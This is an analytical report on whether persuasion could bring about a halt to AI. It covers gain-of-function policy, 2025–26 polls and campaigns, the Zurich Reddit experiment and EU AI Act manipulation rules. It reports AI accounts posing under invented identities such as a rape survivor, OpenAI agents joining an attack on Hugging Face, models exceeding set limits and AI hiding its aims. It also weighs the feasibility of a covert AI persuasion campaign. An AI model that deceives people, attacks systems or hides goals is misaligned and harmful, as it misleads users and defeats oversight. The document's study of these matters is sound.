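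The dispute over gain-of-function research began in 2011, when news emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread more easily between mammals. Wain-Hobson, who supports restrictions, writes in *Headwinds and harm* that journalists reported the work first and only a tiny number of scientists took up the cause. The critics won a temporary halt in October 2014, when the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky projects one by one instead.

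COVID-19 greatly increased public concern, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but Wain-Hobson writes that little happened in the United States. The Biden administration issued a policy in 2024 that he considers weak, and real change came only with new leadership at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, in 2025. That year, President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function work. The agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

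The permanent rules followed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. If a project could have such an outcome, an independent board must first advise on whether it falls under the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Wain-Hobson notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping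 dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like those that started the dispute in 2011.

The government accepts that the policy does not stop all such research, and that stopping all of it would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous experiments that others pay for, but the policy does not prohibit those experiments. Institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. In most cases, researchers may also still design a dangerous organism purely on a computer. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for privately funded work as something officials would explore. A later president could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

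Many scientists object to the ban. The American Society for Microbiology said it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research, according to the article on Huxiu. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but he thinks this policy is so vaguely worded that it could turn out to be either too lax or too strict. The tuberculosis projects illustrate his concern, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. A halt to AI development would face similar disputes, because regulators can measure the computation in a training run but would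 find it much harder to tell which research on algorithms makes AI more dangerous.

Outside the United States, the policy has little force over research that the US government does not fund. The molecular biologist Alina Chan wrote in *The New York Times* that there are now at least 53 laboratories of the highest biosafety level in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. She says that no adequate binding standard governs research that could cause a catastrophe, according to *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender.

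Yudkowsky's challenge has been met only in part. The world is still far from ending the research everywhere, if that is what he meant. But within about three years of his comment, the US government had begun to stop funding experiments that many of its own scientists wanted to continue, so the task was less hopeless than he suggested. Persuasion was only part of the reason. The critics had been making their case since 2011, but the lasting restrictions came after a pandemic had killed millions of people and a new administration had taken office.

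### How far each campaign got

The two campaigns failed at different points in the chain of steps from a persuasive message to an enforced halt.

| Step | Nuclear freeze | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Reach people | Succeeded, through ballots, petitions and the press | Limited until COVID-19 |
| Change their views | Succeeded, with about 60% of votes cast | Concern rose sharply with COVID-19 |
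| Make the change last | Uncertain, as attention fell after 1983 | A small group kept the issue alive from 2011 |
| Turn opinion into political action | Succeeded in the House | Succeeded through a new administration |
| Pass a law in one state | Failed in the Senate | No law, only conditions on federal funding |
| Bring in rival states | Soviet leaders endorsed the idea, but no freeze treaty followed | No international ban |
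| Enforce the halt | Never reached | Possible only against recipients of federal money |

The freeze campaign had more supporters than the campaign against gain-of-function research but achieved less. It needed Congress and the president to agree, while the critics of gain-of-function research needed only the president and the agencies under him. This suggests that persuading a few decision-makers works better than building a large following, provided that they already have the power to act alone. The Soviet Union endorsed the freeze, although people often assume that the rival state will be the obstacle. The American government blocked the freeze in 1983, before anyone could test whether the Soviets would accept inspections.

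### How AI differs

The US government could restrict pathogen research quickly because it funded much of it. It was also the only buyer of American nuclear weapons, so it could have ended production by cancelling orders. Private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI and sell the results to the public. Withholding grants would hardly affect them, and a halt would need a binding law, which neither earlier campaign obtained. The companies would also have far more to lose than the virologists did, and far more money to spend on opposing a halt.

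The harm from AI is also harder to picture. Hiroshima and past pandemics had shown people what they were being asked to prevent, whereas the case for halting AI rests on predictions. Wentworth thinks the most serious problems with AI are the hardest to notice. An AI persuader could explain them patiently to millions of people, but the response to *The Day After* showed that even a vivid picture of a disaster can fail to change what people want their government to do.

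AI falls between the two cases in the number of actors involved. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons in 1983, whereas laboratories in dozens of countries can experiment on pathogens. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models today, and their data centres are much easier to find than a small laboratory. A halt will be harder to enforce if better algorithms let smaller groups catch up. Cheating would also matter more than it did in the nuclear arms race. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, but a single secret AI project could defeat a halt.

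AI could be easier to halt than gain-of-function research if governments see it as a threat to themselves. A commenter under Critch's 2022 essay suggested that gain-of-function research threatens individuals more than governments, whereas states might act to protect themselves if shown convincingly that an AI could overthrow a government. Another replied that COVID-19 had already severely strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. Even after that, the American government took about five years to order the suspension of the riskiest experiments it was funding.

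## The open campaign to slow AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, people who feared advanced AI argued openly for slowing or stopping its development, in a book, public statements, protests and meetings with politicians. By autumn 2026, most Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and the heads of several leading companies had called for a slower pace. The American government still refused to require a slowdown. The campaign suggests how much open argument can achieve and what would be left for a persuasive AI to do.

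### What the campaigners asked for

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they concentrate on why a trained AI would end up with aims that its developers did not intend. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception or join monasteries. Similarly, a company that trained a chatbot to keep users talking might get a system that had quite different aims and hid them until it was powerful enough to act. MIRI wants an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable, lasting into the distant future.

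In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives two ways to achieve this. A few countries could start a treaty that others later join, or campaigners could persuade a company on which the whole industry depends to stop supplying it. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's factories need machines from ASML. If any of the three stopped, AI development would stop too. The second approach would suit a campaign aimed at a few decision-makers, but each company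 would have to give up much of its own business, and countries cut off from chips would have a strong reason to make their own.

People inside AI companies joined the campaign in 2026. Employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to the news agency ANI's September 2026 report on their reactions. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would observe its work on more capable systems but not stop it.

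### Blunt or moderate messages

The campaigners disagree about how strongly to put their case. Moderates want more transparency from companies, better regulation and more research, and they think a cautious tone keeps officials, academics and companies willing to listen. MIRI considers such gains far too small to prevent a catastrophe. It also thinks the public is tired of carefully tested language and might respond to someone who states the danger plainly. Astral Codex Ten observes that both sides honestly believe what they say, and that each also thinks its message is better public relations.

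Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The reviewer, who counts himself a moderate, puts the chance below 25 per cent and estimates that MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99 per cent. An honest campaigner therefore has little choice of tone, because someone who believes the chance is 10 per cent cannot say that everyone will die. An AI could give each listener whichever version worked best, but its operators would not believe some of what it said.

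PauseAI argues cautiously for its radical demand. It tells volunteers not to predict when AGI will arrive or say that AI will take over, since a significant chance of disaster is enough reason to act. It also advises them to rely on well-known experts, use simple language and show their emotions.

The review suggests that neither tone addresses a common reason for rejecting the case. The warning would change everything if it were true, but it is not obviously true and acting on it would be very inconvenient, so many listeners assume it must be false. The reviewer admits to dismissing warnings about falling sperm counts and dying insects in the same way. He thinks the habit is partly sensible, because fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force to prevent a disaster that never came. But the same habit left the United States unprepared for COVID-19.

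On this view, campaigners need to explain why AI deserves an exception, and repeating the evidence that it is dangerous will not do that. This could be a problem for an AI persuader. The systems that beat human debaters did so largely by supplying more facts, but someone who distrusts all predictions of catastrophe may already know enough facts about AI.

The book also reached few people directly. The reviewer expected tens of thousands of people to read its full argument. Even 100,000 readers would be fewer than one American adult in 2,000, so any large effect on opinion would have had to come through journalists, politicians and others who repeated its claims.

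### What the polls measured

Most Americans wanted slower AI development well before the book appeared. *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an August 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a later Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

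The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly does not seem to have changed much in 2026, despite the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts it at 63 per cent in February. A different poll put it at 71 per cent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, a poll for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put it at 64 per cent, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

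The February and September polls give no sign that more people came to think AI was advancing too quickly, and are compatible with a small fall. The two figures are almost identical, but Pew's February poll let people answer that they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll, nearly everyone chose one of the three speeds, and 27 per cent called the pace about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

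Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison because they asked the same question three times. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 53 per cent in late September. Opinion had become more negative before the attack on Hugging Face and did not measurably worsen afterwards.

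Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. When the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue, and the rest did not know. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the remaining answers: 14 per cent for the current pace and 5 per cent for a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, had a similar headline finding, that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

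| Date | What people could say | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Prefer slowing AI development (voters) | 72% | Public Citizen |
| December 2025 | Careful approach / rapid advancement (voters) | About 80% / 20% | Balara |
| February 2026 | Too quickly / about right / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% | Pew Research Center |
| March 2026 | Agree that AI development needs to slow down | 66% | Public Citizen |
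| May 2026 | Pace is too fast | 71% | Tech Newsday |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Pause / continue / don't know | 48% / 31% / 22% | The Blaze |
| 24–27 September 2026 | Stop until evaluated / slow down / same pace / faster | 30% / 47% / 14% / 5% | Quinnipiac University Poll, El Balad |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% | Labow, Fortune |

Even the 30 per cent who chose "stop" did not endorse the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues describe. The stop they chose covered only American companies and would end once evaluators were satisfied. The questions also did not mention what a halt would involve, such as foreign inspections.

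Many people worry about extinction, but the share depends on how the question is worded. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked how large various risks were, only 33 per cent called the risk of human extinction high. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent). Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

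The campaign's main argument therefore differs from the public's main concern. Someone who mostly fears losing a job may want retraining or a tax on automation, and someone who fears criminals using AI may want tighter controls on who can use it. Both can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without wanting an international ban.

Opinion is also dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The remaining opponents of slowing AI may therefore be harder for an AI to persuade, as American voters were in the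 election experiment.

The campaign would start from a weaker position outside the West. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries, and most expected AI to improve life where they lived. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе* reports that negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, although anxiety was also high in countries such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

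### Testing the messages

There is much less evidence about which messages change people's minds. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposes the campaign, discusses one large British study in a letter to readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He reports that the researchers tested several messages meant to raise alarm about AI. Claims about human extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better. Job losses and harm to children were the topics that motivated people to act.

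Ng gives no effect sizes and does not say whether the researchers assigned the messages at random, so his summary is weak evidence, though it fits the polls, in which people rate extinction as less likely than other harms. If he is right, an AI persuader whose operators rewarded it only for winning support might soon switch from talking about extinction to talking about jobs and electricity prices. That could produce a large majority for limits on data centres, but not necessarily for a treaty. The operators would also be hiding their real reason for wanting a treaty.

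An experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to a blunt warning, a moderate one or an unrelated conversation, with an AI delivering some of the warnings and a person delivering others. They would then ask participants for their views on an enforced international halt and its costs, and ask again several months later. Some participants would also hear the industry's reply. Until someone publishes such results, neither MIRI nor the moderates can claim that the evidence favours their message.

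The way people use chatbots also limits how far an AI could deliver the message. Labow reports that before the 2026 midterm elections, 21 per cent of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 per cent to decide how to vote. That audience is far larger than the roughly 1 per cent who answer a campaign's texts, but these people go to a chatbot with their own questions and would reasonably expect an answer that favours neither side.

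### Arguments or events

OpenAI paused some training and cancelled a model release soon after its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. That month OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

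These decisions responded to particular failures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been out for ten months when the agents attacked, and Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for much longer. OpenAI acted within weeks of learning that its agents were responsible.

Argument may have had more effect at Anthropic. The Blaze reports that warnings from current and former employees that AI could kill everyone prompted Amodei to write his essay. Employees are unusually well placed to persuade an AI company, because they know its systems and can resign. Their warnings came during a summer of incidents, though, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents.

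The earlier arguments probably still mattered, because without them executives and journalists might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, to be fixed with better passwords and firewalls. Years of writing about AI systems that escape human control had given them another way to understand the attack. Critics of gain-of-function research had likewise made their case years before COVID-19.

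There is only weak evidence that either arguments or incidents changed public opinion much. Expectations of harm rose between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes both the book and the Superintelligence Statement. But companies were also spending enormous sums on AI at the time, and growing majorities feared its effects on jobs and education. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults had become especially sceptical of its effect on jobs and its use by businesses. Conservatives' worry about extinction did not rise between 2023 and 2026, which is hard to explain if the extinction argument was changing many minds.

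AI companies may have frightened the public themselves. The news site 404 Media, cited by The Insider, suggests that Americans' mood reflects repeated statements by AI enthusiasts and company employees that the technology could destroy all life. Gallup's researchers say they cannot yet explain why people in the West are so anxious.

Local opposition to data centres increased over the summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people against a new one in their area rose from 65 per cent in March to 72 per cent in September, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, which links the opposition to electricity prices and fear of job losses. Blocking data centres could slow AI development, but companies can build elsewhere, and residents who object to their electricity bills may drop their opposition if the company pays them.

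### The opposition

The AI industry has money to oppose limits on its work. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. Such spending can make legislators afraid to back strict limits even when most voters would approve of them. Legislators can expect little protection from voters, because neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

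Ng objects that much of the campaign is propaganda. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he strongly disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and companies that call AI dangerous to block free, openly available competitors. He compares the resulting fear of AI to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies spread for years. He says that regulation then held nuclear power back and that pollution from other fuels caused millions of premature deaths.

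The comparison is a useful reminder that a false alarm can do great harm. If advanced AI would have cured diseases and a halt delayed it for decades, many people would die who could have lived. Ng is also right that campaigners mislead the public when they promote a reason they do not believe. But choosing messages by how well they work is common in politics, and the industry's own campaigns are organised and one-sided too. The existence of propaganda also does not show that the warnings are false.

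Amodei is an obvious target for this suspicion because he wants rivals to slow down along with Anthropic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people usually find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, and slowing down could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. Any AI company that used its own system to campaign for a halt would face the same doubts.

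President Trump has been the campaign's most important opponent. He has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and Fortune reports that he resists slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His spokeswoman said in October that he was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers.

Trump's argument is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone, since China could soon catch up, but much weaker against a joint halt with China, which an American president is better placed than anyone to propose. The public shares part of his concern, since 69 per cent told Quinnipiac that competing with China on AI was important. But 81 per cent said safety should come before staying ahead.

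His position has done him some political damage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports that some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration before the midterms, particularly from its support for data centres. But this pressure is over a local issue, and a candidate can oppose a data centre in Ohio without supporting any limit on what companies build in Texas.

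### What the campaign obtained

The company pauses came closest to a stop, but they were partial and voluntary. Besides the two-week pause in August, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, according to an Associated Press report from that month. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Both pauses applied only to OpenAI, which could decide when to end them.

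Members of Congress from both parties proposed laws on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban developing artificial superintelligence. Pointer wrote in October that none of the proposals was likely to advance soon, with Congress in recess before the elections.

The White House instead chose a voluntary accord with the companies, which Trump and technology executives announced on 29 September. Companies would let independent bodies assess their models and would meet regularly to develop good practices, but the government would impose no new binding rules. A company can keep training more capable models, and the government has no legal means of punishing one that breaks its promises. The accord falls short even of moderate public demands. In a Quinnipiac poll completed two days before the announcement, 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent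 safety standards, even if this slowed development.

Talks with China could matter more, because a halt needs both countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

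Neither measure limits what anyone may build. So far, each government has promised only to warn the other when something goes wrong. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to reduce shared risks and misunderstandings while the two countries continued to compete. When Trump agreed to the alert channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors from one country check whether the other was complying with a treaty.

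## The Reddit experiment and the rules on manipulative AI

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit, to measure how well it persuades people who do not know they are in an experiment. They posted under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. When users found out in April 2025, the deception drew far more attention than the findings, and the researchers gave up plans to publish. A concealed campaign for a halt would likely provoke at least as much anger, although European and American law would probably leave much of the campaign unpunished.

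### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion they are willing to reconsider, and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even in part, the poster awards it a "delta", which creates a public record of successful persuasion.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of their AI, which they assigned to posts at random. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI model guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third version had learned from comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the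 winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The team started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day. By the moderators' count, the accounts posted about 1,700 comments in total.

### The invented identities

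*META*, the CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement telling users about the experiment, gives examples of the false identities. Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor, they include a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement and a patient who received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment from another account, written as if by a domestic violence shelter worker who had seen "firsthand" how talk of men versus women hurts the most vulnerable.

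*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the experiment's comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43 per cent, the writer claimed in the first person to have some identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. All these claims were false, because no such person was behind the account. Many were mundane. One comment defended ordinary people's political judgement by saying that its writer worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most analysts.

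About three quarters of the comments also cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93 per cent openly disagreed with the poster on some point. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to classify the comments, and people checked its work most thoroughly for a different part of the analysis, so the exact percentages are a little uncertain. But the system clearly used invented identities regularly in its arguments.

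The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, but they let the rape survivor's story through. According to Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, their plan allowed reviewers to check a comment shortly after it appeared, and told them to delete any comment that mentioned it was AI-generated. The reviewers were therefore protecting the secrecy of the experiment as well as its participants.

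### What the results are worth

The personalised AI earned a delta on 18 per cent of the posts it answered, the generic one on 17 per cent and the third version on 9 per cent. About 3 per cent of human comments earned one. The researchers ranked the personalised version in the top 1 per cent of the forum's users and the top 2 per cent of its most successful debaters. They wrote that this performance was close to thresholds experts associate with existential risk from AI.

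This last claim is unjustified. The best version earned a delta from fewer than one in five posters, on a forum where people go to have their opinions challenged. A delta can also mean only that someone found a point worth considering. Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later, and in the 2026 experiments with paid participants, most of the effect faded within a year.

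Munger, a social scientist who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, points out that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded every post that was later deleted. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. Munger thinks this could account for the whole effect.

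That seems too strong. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. Even if it had failed on every discarded post, its rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, which is more than twice the human rate.

His other objection is more damaging. The human comments came from whoever replied, often with little effort, and most of those people presumably told the truth about themselves. The AI posted the best of 16 drafts and could invent whatever life story suited the argument. Its higher success rate could have come from better arguments, longer replies or more convincing lies, and the experiment's design makes it impossible to tell which. Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell either, because the released comments are not labelled with the version of the AI that wrote them.

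Personalisation, the most intrusive part of the design, also seems to have achieved almost nothing. The personalised AI did about 1 percentage point better than the generic one, well within the margin of error. This matches the British experiments of 2025, where personal information added little to persuasion. A campaign that secretly profiled voters would take on a large legal and political risk for very little extra persuasion.

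### The researchers' defence

The researchers had a serious reason for secrecy. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being studied. In messages that Ho quotes, the researchers argued that such experiments cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors". They also said the subject mattered enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, that people on r/changemyview had asked for counter-arguments, and that a university ethics committee had approved the study.

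A university spokesperson told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee that approved the study had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team broke the rules. According to the moderators, the committee originally approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

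Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) when researchers may study people without their consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as someone studying pupils has to ask the school. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study too risky to qualify, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

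The moderators argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. But a test on downloaded discussions cannot show whether a real poster would change their mind, so the researchers were right that their question needed some kind of field experiment. The experiment did not, however, need an AI that falsely claimed to have been raped. An AI limited to arguments and evidence would have answered the question more clearly, because nobody could have credited its success to invented stories.

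### What happened after the disclosure

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told users about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands.

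At first, the university's ethics committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The university also distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo spoke to her.

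Many users felt betrayed. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, had joined the forum to escape the hostility of other social media. He told Ho that the experiment left him feeling violated, though he still thought the researchers meant well. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, was more worried about the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether people will still trust that they are not debating bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't.

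Campaigners who secretly used AI to argue for a halt would probably face a harsher reaction than the Zurich researchers, who argued many sides of many questions and had no stake in who won. The campaigners would have deceived people to change the law, and their opponents could use this to discredit everyone who wants to slow AI, including those who had been honest. The reaction would be worse still because one of the main arguments for a halt is that AI systems may deceive people and escape human control, and the campaigners would have used a deceptive AI to make that argument.

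The case is less informative about how soon anyone would discover such a campaign. The researchers reported that no user ever suspected their accounts of using AI, and the public learned of the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it. But Reddit had hidden more than 60 per cent of the accounts within two weeks, without knowing their purpose. The national campaign estimated earlier would hold about 250,000 conversations, well over a hundred times the number of comments in the experiment, and would employ more people who might talk to a journalist. The organisers would need a great deal of luck to keep it secret for the years that a halt might take.

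### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, so it was in force for the last weeks of the Reddit experiment. It can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

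A campaign breaks this rule only if it meets four conditions. The AI must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The result must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

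| Condition | Open campaign that makes true claims | Concealed campaign with invented identities |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not met | Met |
| Distorted behaviour | Probably not met, since fair argument changes behaviour without distorting it | Probably met if the aim is to change votes or petitions |
| Impaired decision | Probably not met | Plausible, but hard to prove |
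| Significant harm | Doubtful | Doubtful in most cases |

The open campaign should avoid the ban at the first condition. In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. But disclosing the use of AI would not be enough to make a campaign safe. In the British experiments, about 30 per cent of the claims produced under the most persuasive settings were inaccurate. If organisers knew this and kept those settings, a regulator could argue that they were deceiving people on purpose.

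The third condition is hard to establish for the concealed campaign because experiments measure averages. A court might accept that fake nurses and fake engineers had raised support for a halt by several points, but it would still be hard to identify which people changed their minds because of the lie and which would have been persuaded by the same argument from an honest source.

The fourth condition would probably protect even the concealed campaign. Signing a petition or voting for a party that supports a halt does not obviously harm the person who does it. An engineer who lost her job because of the halt would have suffered a real loss, but only after a parliament had decided to impose it. The clearest cases of harm would be personal, such as a rape victim who confided in a fake survivor and then learned the truth. Regulators might also argue that deceiving voters on a large scale harms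 a whole group, but the Act was not written mainly for such cases, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

### Disclosure and free speech

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the Act are a more practical obstacle to secrecy because they require no proof of harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that texts voters would have to identify itself by its first message. The experiments on disclosure suggest that this would make the campaign only slightly less persuasive.

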